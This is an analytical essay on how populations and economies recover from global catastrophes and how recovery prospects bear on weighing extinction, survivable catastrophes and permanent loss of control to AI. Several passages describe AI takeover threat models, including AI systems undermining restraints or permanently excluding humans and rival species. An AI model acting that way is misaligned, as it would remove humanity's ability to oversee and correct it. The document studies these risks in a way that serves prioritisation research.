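# How fast societies recover from catastrophes, and what this implies for prioritizing AI risks

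## What counts as recovery from a catastrophe

Recovery from a global catastrophe is the process by which the survivors of an event that killed a large share of humanity rebuild the population, living standards, technology, and working institutions they lost. They might regain all of these, settle at a lower level, or keep declining. *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe*, a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), observes that researchers have extensively studied the causes and prevention of such events but have neglected what happens to the survivors.

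How well societies recover from catastrophes matters to anyone deciding how to spend limited money or time on AI risks. They could try to stop AI from killing everyone, or to prevent AI disasters that would kill many people but leave survivors, such as a pandemic from a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help. They could also try to keep people from permanently losing control of AI systems, which might happen without mass death. The choice depends on how likely each outcome is, how much money and time it would take to prevent, and what would happen afterwards. The difference between killing half of humanity and killing all of it is very large if survivors rebuild within a few generations, and smaller if they never do.

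Talk of AI "doom" mixes these outcomes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), some people use the word to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. This makes the published probabilities hard to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI, distinguished between the outcomes. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build AI far beyond human ability without better ways of making it do what they intend, and he adds that most people could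 then die.

### Three outcomes

Extinction means the death of every human being, with no human descendants. The definition mentions descendants because the gradual evolution of *Homo sapiens* into another species would not be a concern in itself, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). AI systems that outlived humanity would not be human descendants, but Greaves holds that even this succession need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint if the successors had the intelligence and sentience that make human lives matter. To cause extinction, an event would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, as ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species* (2025).

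A non-extinction catastrophe is an event that kills at least 1% of humanity within about a decade but leaves survivors. At today's population of 8.3 billion, 1% is about 83 million people. Proposed thresholds for a global catastrophe vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world population. The 1% threshold falls between these two death tolls, and the 1918 influenza meets it, having killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people. The category ranges from a pandemic like that one to a war that leaves a few thousand people alive, and there is no reason to expect the same recovery from both.

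A severe catastrophe may cause collapse, which is a large, lasting, worldwide loss of population or of economic and political complexity. How long a collapse lasts is a separate question from whether it can ever end. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that societies could stay diminished for centuries and still be able to rebuild.

Permanent loss of control means that humanity can no longer decide its own future and has almost no chance of ever regaining that ability. People may still survive, even in large numbers and in comfort. This could happen through an AI takeover, in which AI systems that humans do not control gain decisive power over the world, whether or not many people die. Most official definitions of "loss of control" are broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, applies the term where regaining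 control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies it where there is "no clear path to regaining control". These definitions include some events from which humanity recovers, since people might regain control even when doing so is extremely costly. They also cover both AI systems actively undermining the measures meant to restrain them and people passively handing over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

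Calling a catastrophe permanent is a prediction, except in the case of extinction, where nobody is left to reverse it. Greaves gives the example of a worldwide dictatorship, set up with the help of AI, that looks certain to last. An observer writing shortly after the takeover could not know that it would. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about collapse, arguing that a society's failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

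The outcomes can also overlap. A takeover might kill everyone, most people or nobody, and the survivors of a catastrophe might no longer have a say in their future. Philosophers call the broader category "existential catastrophe", which Greaves treats as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. A death toll alone isn't enough to determine whether an event qualifies. A large and healthy population could be permanently powerless, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, and the survivors of an event with extraordinary mortality could still recover.

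### What can recover

Population is the easiest measure of recovery to count, and people often use it in place of the others. But output per person, the value of goods and services an economy produces in a year divided by its population, can move in the opposite direction. If half the population suddenly disappeared and the farms and factories did not, each remaining worker would have twice as much land and machinery (Alexandrie and Eden 2023, *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*). Living standards for ordinary people did rise after the Black Death. A country's output per person can therefore be higher than before a catastrophe while its population is still half its earlier size.

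*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a modelling study of how civilisations collapse and rebuild, describes technological recovery with two numbers. The recovery fraction is the share of knowledge, technology and other resources that survives the collapse, and the recovery delay is how long rebuilding takes. Preparation can improve both. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, with over a million seed samples, raises the fraction for agriculture. But a fraction that looks high may not shorten the delay much, because a good deal of technical skill exists only in people. *Population After a Catastrophe*, an analysis by a researcher at the charity-research group CEARCH, gives the example of survivors who have the documents about a hydroelectric plant but lack the expertise to run it.

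Institutions and values are the hardest to score. Sienicki and Sienicki do not require a recovered world to have today's institutions, only enough capacity for a viable human future. That seems right, but it means a world could count as recovered if it regained its population and industry under much worse rulers. *Population After a Catastrophe* treats this as a serious possibility. It argues that people in rich countries now want small families and would still want them after a disaster, so the societies that did grow back to full size might not share the old world's values. They might have authoritarian governments or rigid roles for women, or an unusually strong sense of duty to the future.

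A claim that civilisation would recover in a hundred years means little unless we know what would recover, and how far. GCRI distinguishes adaptation, in which survivors learn to live under the new conditions, from the recovery of civilisation. *How long until recovery after collapse*, part of an ongoing literature review on societal collapse, treats recovery time as depending on how complex the society was at the start, how much it lost, and what level it is trying to reach. Survivors who still farm need only move from pre-industrial to industrial society, while those who have fallen back to hunting and gathering must first develop agriculture again.

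### Level, trend and the time regrowth takes

Suppose a population of 8 billion grows by 1% a year and a catastrophe kills half of it. If growth continues at 1%, the population will return to level, meaning the size it had before the catastrophe, after 69 years. Without the catastrophe, it would have reached 16 billion by then. A return to trend means reaching the size the population would have had without the catastrophe. At 1% growth, the population never returns to trend, because it stays at half that size. To return to trend, it must for a while grow faster than it would have without the catastrophe. At 2% a year, it would return to level in 35 years and to trend in 69.

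The same distinction applies to an economy, and it greatly affects how much is lost in a catastrophe. A world that returns to trend loses the people who died and the births that would have taken place in the meantime, while one that only returns to its old level may continue to have half as many people as it would have had.

For a population that grows at a steady rate, the time needed to return to level is

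T = ln(1/(1 − d)) / g

where T is the number of years, d is the share of people killed, g is the yearly growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm. The derivation is short. The catastrophe leaves a fraction 1 − d of the population, steady growth multiplies that fraction by e^(gT) over T years, and the old size returns when the product equals one. For a 50% loss and 1% growth, ln 2 is 0.693, and dividing by 0.01 gives 69 years. For a 99% loss, ln 100 is 4.605, which gives about 460 years.

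| Share killed | 2% growth | 1% growth | 0.5% growth | 0.1% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 years | 11 years | 21 years | 105 years |
| 50% | 35 years | 69 years | 139 years | 690 years |
| 90% | 115 years | 230 years | 460 years | 2,300 years |
| 99% | 230 years | 460 years | 920 years | 4,600 years |

Recovery time rises slowly with the death toll. A 99% loss leaves a fiftieth as many survivors as a 50% loss, but regrowth takes less than seven times as long. Recovery time also depends heavily on the growth rate, which has varied widely. Ortiz-Ospina (2026) reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* that world population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020. Between the years 1000 and 1500 it was nearer 0.1%, and *Population After a Catastrophe* calculates that a world of 1 billion people growing at that rate would need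 about 2,000 years to reach 8 billion. Three generations would be enough if every woman had four children who lived to adulthood, though the same analysis notes that the world has never sustained growth that fast.

Even 1% is now a high estimate of annual population growth. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections, gives growth of 0.83% in 2026 and 0.5% by 2046, with the population shrinking by 2084. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that the population will peak within this century.

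A population with negative growth never regains its old size. If it has lost half its members and then shrinks by 0.5% a year, it halves again in 139 years. Growth that starts out positive and fades can have the same result. If growth fell in a straight line between the projected figures, world population would rise by roughly 25% before peaking. So if a catastrophe today killed more than about a fifth of humanity and left those growth rates unchanged, the population would never get back to 8.3 billion. It might still return to trend if the number of survivors held steady, since the population without the catastrophe would eventually have shrunk to the same size. Growth rates would surely change after a disaster on that scale, and the main question for the demographic evidence is whether they would rise or fall.

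### How to count people who do not yet exist

The usual way to compare uncertain outcomes is by expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose one programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and another lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing 10% of humanity by a full percentage point. Each saves 8.3 million present lives in expectation. If the population would stay 10% below trend forever after the catastrophe, the two programmes also save equal numbers of future lives in expectation. If it would soon return to trend, the extinction programme saves far more. Alexandrie and Eden express this comparison through what they call the long-term value ratio, which is the share of all present and future lives lost in an event divided by the share of present lives lost.

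Future lives count at full weight only under certain ethical assumptions. On the total view of population ethics, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so an additional good life makes the world better even though nobody would be worse off without it. Many philosophers disagree, including those who hold person-affecting views, who care about improving people's lives but give little or no weight to creating additional happy people.

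A zero discount rate on welfare means that a given amount of well-being counts the same whenever it occurs. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life lived 460 years from now would count for about a hundredth of a life today, and lives in the distant future would count for almost nothing. Alexandrie and Eden point out that someone can reject discounting of welfare and still discount future money, since an extra dollar does less for people who are richer. Arguments about the long run usually also assume that humanity's future is likely to be long and its lives mostly good.

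People who accept much of this still disagree about which AI outcome most needs preventing, and others reject the ethical assumptions. Some put extinction first, following Derek Parfit's comparison between killing 99% of people and killing everyone. They argue that only extinction rules out every later generation, while the survivors of anything less would probably rebuild. Others think large catastrophes with survivors matter about as much as extinction per person killed, because the population may never return to trend. A third group worries most about permanent loss of control, which they think could ruin the far future as lastingly as extinction and is more likely to happen. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* finds that concern about non-extinction risks is growing among people who give great weight to the far future. Still others, in the spirit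 of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, think priorities should follow the deaths and losses that people alive now and in the coming decades would suffer, whatever happens to later generations.

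## The case for preventing extinction first

The case for putting extinction first goes back to a comparison in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between killing 99% and killing 100% was "very much greater".

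At today's population, the war that kills 99% of people would cause about 8.2 billion deaths, and killing the rest would add another 83 million. Parfit's ranking depends on counting the descendants of people alive now, as well as those people themselves. In a passage that Alexandrie and Eden quote, he notes that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Survivors could continue that history. Even a far shorter future would be enough to support his ranking. If humanity lasted another million years with only 10 million births a year, a small fraction of today's number, 10 trillion more people would be born, over a thousand times the death toll of the 99% war.

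Beckstead, Singer and Wage make the same point about the past. If the Toba supervolcano had wiped out humanity when it erupted some 3,000 generations ago, they argue, the deaths at the time would have been trivial next to the loss of the roughly 100 billion lives lived since.

Parfit also had a reason for preventing extinction that does not depend on counting lives. According to Coghlan's *What's The Worst That Could Happen*, Parfit thought religious assumptions had held ethics back, and that it might now progress further than any other subject if people survived to work on it. Coghlan would add science, art and the rest of human achievement. This argument may appeal to readers who doubt that extra happy people make the world better. But it depends just as much on recovery, because a few million people who remained foragers permanently would probably make little progress in moral philosophy.

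### Bostrom and Ord

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that our supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom argued that preventing a disaster that would rule out settlement matters more than speeding up technology, because galaxies last for billions of years and we could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Cutting the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point is worth 1% of the whole future, which is 10 million years if the future lasts a billion. He concluded that for anyone who wants to maximise total welfare, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

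Bostrom's existential risks include extinction and events that permanently and drastically reduce what intelligent life from Earth could achieve. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form. In an interview with Andy Fitch, his example of unrecoverable collapse is a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. Ord would class this as an existential catastrophe even though millions of people might survive.

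A collapse that people can reverse is different from an existential catastrophe. The astronomer Martin Rees once put the chance of civilisational collapse at 1 in 2, while Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6. Ord explains in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* that the two numbers measure different things, because Rees included collapses after which "things might pick up".

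Ord also calculates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of humanity's potential out of reach each year. At that rate, humanity would lose one part in 500,000 of its potential during 10,000 years of rebuilding. On this view, how long a recovery takes hardly matters compared with whether it happens, unless a slow recovery exposes survivors to further disasters.

Ord's estimates for particular risks fit this picture. He gives nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and AI that does not share human aims 1 in 10. The forum author Arepo infers in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025) that Ord sees extinction as the main part of existential risk, since he presumably does not think nuclear catastrophe is that much less likely than the others. The inference seems fair for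 nuclear war, because the low figure makes sense if survivors would usually rebuild. It works less well for AI, because Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also covers futures in which people survive in a permanent dystopia.

### The argument as premises

Alexandrie and Eden, who challenge the argument, break it into premises. They treat the irreversibility of extinction as part of the background, but it deserves a line of its own:

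1. The value of an action that affects population grows in proportion to the number of good lives it adds, whenever people live them.
2. In expectation, the great majority of lives lie in the far future, and those lives will be good.
3. If a catastrophe leaves survivors, the population eventually returns to trend.
4. Extinction cannot be undone.
5. Saving lives is the most cost-effective way to enlarge the population of the far future.

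It follows that extra money should go first to preventing extinction. If most of the value lies in the far future, an action matters mainly through its effect on how many people live then. If survivors always recover, deaths affect that number only in an extinction. The premise about saving lives excludes other ways of increasing the future population, such as changing how many children people want or permanently increasing the supply of natural resources.

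People dispute every one of these premises. Those with person-affecting views reject the idea that adding good lives makes the world better in proportion. But Alexandrie and Eden cite work showing that some rival theories, including one that ranks populations by average welfare, have nearly the same practical implications if there are enough other lives that our choices cannot affect. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the expected future is so vast, given how many risks humanity would have to survive.

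The premise that societies would recover is the one we can best test with evidence. We can study how populations and economies responded to plagues, wars and famines, and what makes people have more or fewer children. No experiment will settle whether an additional happy life is good, and nobody can check a forecast for the next million years. Two of the three fertility models that Alexandrie and Eden examine don't guarantee recovery.

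Parfit's ranking depends on this premise, because it holds only if the survivors of the 99% war and their descendants would number more than half as many people as would have lived under peace. If the population stayed forever at 1% of what it would have been under peace, killing the last 1% would add little to the loss.

The long-term value ratio shows how much the case for preventing extinction first depends on recovery. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years at a steady size, and a catastrophe kills half of it. If the gap closes in a straight line over 500 years, the population is on average 25% short during that time, and 0.0125% of all future lives are lost. Dividing by the 50% of present lives lost gives a ratio of 0.00025. Extinction has a ratio of 1, so it is 4,000 times worse per present life lost. If the population instead stays at half its trend forever, the catastrophe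 also has a ratio of 1. When recovery is uncertain, the ratio depends almost entirely on the chance of never recovering. A 10% chance of staying at half gives a ratio of about 0.1. The case for preventing extinction first therefore requires recovery to be very likely, not just more likely than not.

Arepo argues that even after a full return to trend, survivors must still get through their own time of perils, the period when a civilisation can destroy itself and is not yet safe from doing so. In one version of Arepo's model, this period began in 1945, lasts 120 years and carries a 0.1% risk of collapse each year. Our civilisation has about 40 years left in it, so its chance of getting through is 0.999^40, or 96%. A later civilisation would start the period again with poorer ores and less fuel. If that slowed progress by a factor of four, the period would last 480 years and the chance of getting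 through would fall to 62%. If it slowed progress by a factor of sixteen, the chance would be 15%.

Arepo acknowledges that these multipliers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Scrap metal and surviving machines would help at first, but Arepo expects the benefit to be small. The model does show that a society could regain everything we have now and still have lost most of its long-run prospects.

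### Could another species take humanity's place?

The extinction of *Homo sapiens* could not be undone, because the chance that evolution would produce the same genome twice is effectively zero. But another intelligent species could evolve, and someone who cares about good lives in general might not mind which species lives them.

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, thinks this would very probably happen if the extinction did not involve advanced AI. He considers a repeat of the catastrophe that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Since humans appeared within 66 million years of it, he takes that as the average wait for an intelligent species, then doubles it to 132 million to allow for further mass extinctions along the way. He also assumes that the wait follows an exponential distribution, which means that a new species is equally likely to appear in any given year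 if none has appeared before. The probability that none has appeared after t million years is then

P = e^(−t/132)

Grilo gives evolution a billion years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. That makes P equal to e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. (The doubling is more cautious than his own model requires. If the yearly chance never changes, a mass extinction destroys no accumulated progress, and the average wait stays at 66 million years.)

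A billion years is probably an overestimate. Arepo replied that the climate would change dramatically long before the oceans evaporated, leaving perhaps 100 to 500 million years for intelligent life. Ord also told Big Think that complex life has about 500 million years left. Grilo's formula gives a 2.3% chance of no replacement if 500 million years remain, and 47% if only 100 million do.

The average wait is even harder to estimate. Grilo's figure comes from the only case we know of, and that case had to be a success however rarely intelligent species evolve, because otherwise we wouldn't be here to make the estimate. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared fairly late in the Sun's life and concluded that human-like life usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, as Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist*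 explains. The table applies the same formula to different waits.

| Average wait | 1 billion habitable years | 500 million | 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 million years | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 132 million years | 0.05% | 2.3% | 47% |
| 1 billion years | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 10 billion years | 90% | 95% | 99% |

*Chance that no new intelligent species evolves.*

The shortest wait is Grilo's figure for an extinction that spares chimpanzees, as a pathogen that infected only people might. It is based on the time humans took to evolve after the two lineages split. But chimpanzees have had those same millions of years and have not built a civilisation, so the figure looks far too low.

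Biologists disagree about how predictable intelligence is. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris points to crows, dolphins and octopuses as evidence that it evolves repeatedly. Stephen Jay Gould thought that a rerun of life's history would turn out entirely differently. A recent challenge to Carter's model supports Conway Morris's view, and the microbiologist Jennifer Macalady, who co-wrote it, calls humans a predictable outcome of the planet's evolution. Arepo raises the possibility that human reasoning was an accident, perhaps a product of sexual selection, since abstract thought had little survival value for hunter-gatherers. Grilo prefers to rely on how long the transition took, because there is so little data for choosing between theories of why it happened. But animals like crows are far from building a civilisation, and we know of only one species that has, so Grilo's 0.05% is far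 too confident. Ord calls re-evolution a safety net but "a much smaller chance than people imagine".

A replacement species might also do less with its future than humanity would have. It might not share the values that make a human future worth wanting, although Grilo sees no reason to expect worse values from an equally capable species. It might also lack resources that we had used up. Arepo estimates that nature could at best form about as much fossil fuel again, while nuclear fuel would never return and the phosphorus we have washed into the sea would stay scattered. Suppose that a replacement is 98% likely and that its future would on average be worth half of ours. Extinction would then still destroy about 51% of the future's expected value. On these assumptions, extinction is less final than Parfit assumed, but still far worse than a catastrophe from which people recover.

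All this assumes that whatever causes extinction stops affecting the planet once humans are gone. A pathogen would stop, even if someone had designed it with an AI model's help. So would AI systems that broke down once nobody was left to run the power stations.

If an AI killed everyone, evolution could replace humanity only if the AI stopped working early enough, or if it preserved a rich biosphere and then allowed a rival to develop. A new intelligent species would need millions of years to evolve, on land and with energy that the AI might use for its own purposes, and the AI would already have defeated one technological civilisation. Ord points out to Fitch that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans today. Any animals that began to develop intelligence would be at the mercy of the AI in the same way.

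Grilo leaves AI-caused extinction out of his estimate because he thinks the AI systems might have valuable futures of their own. If they do not, extinction by a lasting AI is nearly irreversible, more so than extinction by a pandemic. But such an AI could exclude human survivors from the future as effectively as it could exclude a newly evolved species. Its permanence is therefore a reason to fear an AI takeover whether or not the takeover kills everyone.

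## The case that large catastrophes with survivors matter as much

Alexandrie and Eden accept the ethics behind putting extinction first but dispute its demographic assumptions. They published their argument as a working paper in July 2023 and as a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* in August 2025. They grant that preventing extinction may be as valuable as Parfit and Bostrom thought. But if the population never makes up for the people lost in a smaller catastrophe, they argue, preventing that catastrophe could be at least as good a use of money.

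### Deriving the long-term value ratio

Alexandrie and Eden imagine policymakers who care only about people alive now, and a philanthropist with a small budget who cares equally about every generation. The philanthropist wants to know where an extra dollar does the most good, given how the policymakers have already spent their money.

U is the number of present lives and W is the number of present and future lives combined, both scaled to equal 1 if no catastrophe happens. An event that kills a quarter of humanity lowers U to 0.75. If it also reduces present and future lives combined by a tenth, W falls to 0.9. The subscript 0 marks the world without a catastrophe, and i marks the world after event i.

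The probability of event i depends on the money mᵢ that goes into preventing it, through a function Cᵢ(mᵢ). More money makes the event less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Policymakers divide a fixed budget among the risks to make the expected number of present lives as large as possible:

U₀ + Σ Cᵢ(mᵢ)(Uᵢ − U₀)

Once they have found the best division, they cannot save more present lives by moving a dollar from one risk to another. The last dollar must therefore do equal good everywhere:

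Cᵢ′(mᵢ)(Uᵢ − U₀) = λ

Here Cᵢ′ is the change in probability from one more dollar, and λ is the resulting gain in expected present lives, which is the same for every risk. The philanthropist values that dollar at Cᵢ′(mᵢ)(Wᵢ − W₀). Since the policymakers' condition means that Cᵢ′ equals λ/(Uᵢ − U₀), substitution gives

value of an extra dollar = λ × (Wᵢ − W₀)/(Uᵢ − U₀)

The fraction on the right is the long-term value ratio. Because λ is the same for every risk, the ratio alone determines which risk the philanthropist should choose. The ratio omits an event's likelihood and how hard it is to prevent, since the policymakers have already taken both into account.

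If policymakers divide their spending to save as many present lives as possible, the last million dollars spent on each risk should save the same expected number of lives. So if the last million spent on preventing extinction lowers its probability by one in a billion, the last million spent on preventing a war that would kill half of humanity must lower that war's probability by two in a billion. One of these sums can then be more valuable than the other only if the losses it prevents would last longer.

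Extinction scores 1 because it reduces both U and W to zero, and (0 − 1)/(0 − 1) = 1. If society recovers at all from another event, that event scores lower, because the share of all lives lost is then smaller than the share of present lives lost.

How far the score falls depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If half of humanity dies and the population returns to trend in a straight line over 200 years, the loss equals 50 normal years of human life. That loss is 5% of a 1,000-year future, which gives a ratio of 0.1, but only 0.005% of a million-year future, which gives a ratio of 0.0001.

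The death toll cancels out of this calculation. If a catastrophe killed 10% of people and the gap closed over the same 200 years, the loss would equal 10 normal years, and the ratio would again be 0.1 for a 1,000-year future. With straight-line recovery, the ratio is the recovery time divided by twice the length of the future.

| Time to return to trend | Future of 1,000 years | Future of 10,000 years | Future of 1 million years |
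| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 years | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 500 years | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| 1,000 years | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Long-term value ratio of a catastrophe with straight-line recovery.*

### Three models of how survivors would choose family size

Alexandrie and Eden start with a pure population shock, an event that kills people but leaves buildings, machines and land intact. A pandemic comes close to this. Whether the population then returns to trend depends on how many children survivors have.

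With fewer workers for the same machines and land, each worker produces more. Alexandrie and Eden assume that about a third of income goes to the owners of capital. On that assumption, if half the workers died, output per worker and wages would both rise by 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Total output would fall by 37%, but survivors would on average be richer. The three models differ in how this affects the number of births.

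In the social determinants model, social norms set the family size that couples aim for, and higher wages don't change it. After a catastrophe that kills half of all people, the population grows or shrinks at the same rate as it would have otherwise, so it stays 50% below trend until the norms change. The ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size.

In the Malthusian model, a fixed supply of natural resources limits how many people the economy can support. If half the population dies, each survivor has more land, so incomes rise. People can then afford more children, which economists call the income effect, and fertility stays above replacement until the population returns to its old size. In his 1798 essay on population, Thomas Malthus argued that people would always multiply until they were living at subsistence level, but Alexandrie and Eden call any model in which resources set the limit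 Malthusian. If parents prefer small families, the population may stop growing while people still live comfortably. The Malthusian model is the only one of the three in which recovery from a pure population shock is certain.

The economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro developed the third model in the late 1980s, and it has become a standard tool for studying the economics of modern fertility. People in this model care about their own consumption, how many children they have, and how well off each child will be:

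u = c^σ + α n^(1−ε) u′

Here u is a person's well-being, c is their consumption, n is the number of children and u′ is the well-being of each child. The parameter α measures how much people value having children. The exponents σ and 1 − ε are both below one, so each extra dollar of consumption and each extra child adds less than the one before. People divide their income between consuming, raising children and leaving them wealth. Raising a child takes goods and working time. Alexandrie and Eden set the time at 16% of a parent's total, or about four years of work in a 25-year generation.

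Higher wages therefore push fertility in opposite directions. Survivors can afford more children (the income effect again). But the four years of work that a child takes now cost 26% more in lost pay, so survivors also have a reason to work more and have fewer children (the substitution effect). If the substitution effect is stronger, the population keeps falling after the catastrophe, and the ratio rises above 1.

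In the Barro-Becker model, fertility returns to normal once wages do, but the period of unusual fertility may permanently change the size of the population. The model has no fixed stock of land that would return the population to its earlier size, because people can produce more of every kind of capital.

Alexandrie and Eden used standard parameter values to estimate which effect would be stronger. They assumed no technological progress and set α so that the population would hold steady without a catastrophe. When less than about 13% of people die, the income effect is stronger and the population partly recovers. Above 13%, the substitution effect is stronger and the eventual loss is larger than the initial one. The ratio of eventual to initial loss peaks at just under 2.4, when about 35% of people die.

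A ratio of 2.4 at a 35% loss means that the population ends up more than 80% below its old level. The catastrophe would leave 65% of people alive, and their descendants would then dwindle to about a quarter of that number in a world of high wages and intact cities. (The ratio has to fall again for deadlier events, because no event can remove more than 100% of the future. If half of humanity dies, the ratio cannot exceed 2.)

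This is hard to believe as a forecast. At the 5% yearly depreciation that Alexandrie and Eden assume, 72% of the machines and buildings that make workers so productive would wear out within a generation. So the decline could continue only if survivors kept replacing this capital, or if each small generation kept workers scarce for the next. Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that there could be catastrophes with a ratio above 1, and they warn against concluding anything stronger because both the model and its parameters are uncertain.

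### Is the Malthusian model true of modern societies?

If the case for prioritizing extinction requires that survivors recover, and only the Malthusian model guarantees recovery, then the case depends heavily on that model. Alexandrie and Eden note that economists generally consider the model irrelevant to modern fertility. Since the industrial revolution, incomes have risen and fertility has fallen, the opposite of what Malthus would have expected. *Population After a Catastrophe* points out that Canada and Australia have abundant resources but fertility well below replacement, while women in much poorer Nigeria have about five children each. Resources don't seem to limit output much either. Kuruc (2026) reviews the evidence in *Low Fertility and Population Decline* and concludes that resource availability is not an important constraint in a modern economy.

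The Malthusian model could become relevant again if a catastrophe destroyed the modern economy and survivors had to live by subsistence farming. They would again depend on the amount of land they had. The model would predict that the population would regrow, but only to the number of people that such farming could feed.

It could also become relevant if the economy grew enough. Alexandrie and Eden describe a future in which AI multiplies machine labour and capital until energy or land runs short. Evolution could have a similar effect, since groups that have more children make up a growing share of each generation. In either case, a pure population shock would change the number of people only temporarily.

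But even in a Malthusian world, preventing extinction isn't necessarily the best way to help future generations. If farmland limits the population, permanently losing a tenth of the farmland would lower the population by a tenth forever. Preventing that loss has a ratio of 1, the same as preventing extinction.

Alexandrie and Eden say that settling space sooner might even have a ratio above 1, because it would permanently add resources while perhaps doing nothing for people alive now. This holds only if policymakers already spend something on settlement. If they don't, the last dollar need not do as much good there as elsewhere, which the derivation of the ratio assumes. Alexandrie and Eden also acknowledge that earlier work, including Bostrom's and Ord's, generally finds preventing extinction far more cost-effective than speeding up settlement.

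### Catastrophes that also destroy capital

Wars and asteroids kill people and destroy cities and factories. Alexandrie and Eden's most robust argument concerns an all-factor shock, which destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. The argument does not depend on whether the income or the substitution effect is stronger.

The argument starts from constant returns to scale, a standard assumption that doubling every input to production doubles output. If K is capital, N is the number of workers and A is a constant, the Barro-Becker economy produces roughly

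Y = A K^(1/3) N^(2/3)

Suppose a nuclear war kills half of the people and destroys half of the capital. Because the two exponents add up to one, output also halves, so output per person, wages and the return on savings don't change. Parents in these models respond only to their own income and wealth, so they have as many children as they would have had without the war. The population therefore stays 50% below trend forever, and the ratio is 1.

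| Model | Ratio for a pure population shock | Ratio for an all-factor shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social determinants | 1 | 1 |
| Malthusian | Below 1, and near 0 if the future is long | 1 |
| Barro-Becker | Below 1 if under about 13% die, above 1 if more die | 1 |

The Malthusian entry for an all-factor shock holds only if the event also permanently destroys natural resources in the same proportion. Few events would do this. Farmland and ore deposits would survive most wars, and if resources limit population, the population would eventually grow back to that limit.

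A catastrophe is also unlikely to destroy equal shares of people and capital. If a war killed 10% of people and destroyed half the factories, capital per person would fall by 44%, and wages would drop. The income and substitution effects would both reverse, because survivors would be less able to afford children but would lose less pay by having them. Recovery is not guaranteed in the models in that case either.

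Alexandrie and Eden also set aside the effect of population size on technological progress. A world with half as many people would probably have fewer researchers and slower progress, which could leave later generations poorer as well as smaller.

Permanent losses matter so much because they grow with the whole future. In another chapter of the same book, Ord compares ways of changing humanity's long-term course. He explains in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025) that some changes grow in value only with how long humanity lasts or only with how good an average year is, while preventing existential catastrophe grows in value with both. The loss from a permanent 50% drop in population also grows with both, since half the people are missing from every later year. The loss from a 200-year recovery is equivalent to 50 years, however long humanity lasts.

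### An illustration with bed nets

Alexandrie and Eden present a calculation about an intervention that does the opposite of an all-factor shock, adding people and capital in equal proportion. They use it to respond to the possible objection that no one could buy protection against such a shock.

They use the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that malaria bed nets save a life for about $5,000. To keep capital per person constant, the donor must also add one person's share of the world's capital. World output per person is about $12,000 a year, and a third of it, $4,000, is income from capital. If capital has to earn 10% a year, half to cover depreciation and half as a return to its owners, then $4,000 of income requires $40,000 of capital. Saving a life without reducing capital per person therefore costs about $45,000, nearly 90% of which pays for capital.

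On these figures, $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life. In the Barro-Becker model, this makes the population permanently larger by 0.0022 divided by 8 billion. Multiplying by an estimate from Greaves and William MacAskill that 10^24 people will live in the future gives

0.0022 × 10^24 / (8 × 10^9) = 2.75 × 10^11

or 275 billion extra lives for $100. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that the same sum would save 200 million lives if spent on preventing biological catastrophes, and 300,000 if spent on detecting asteroids.

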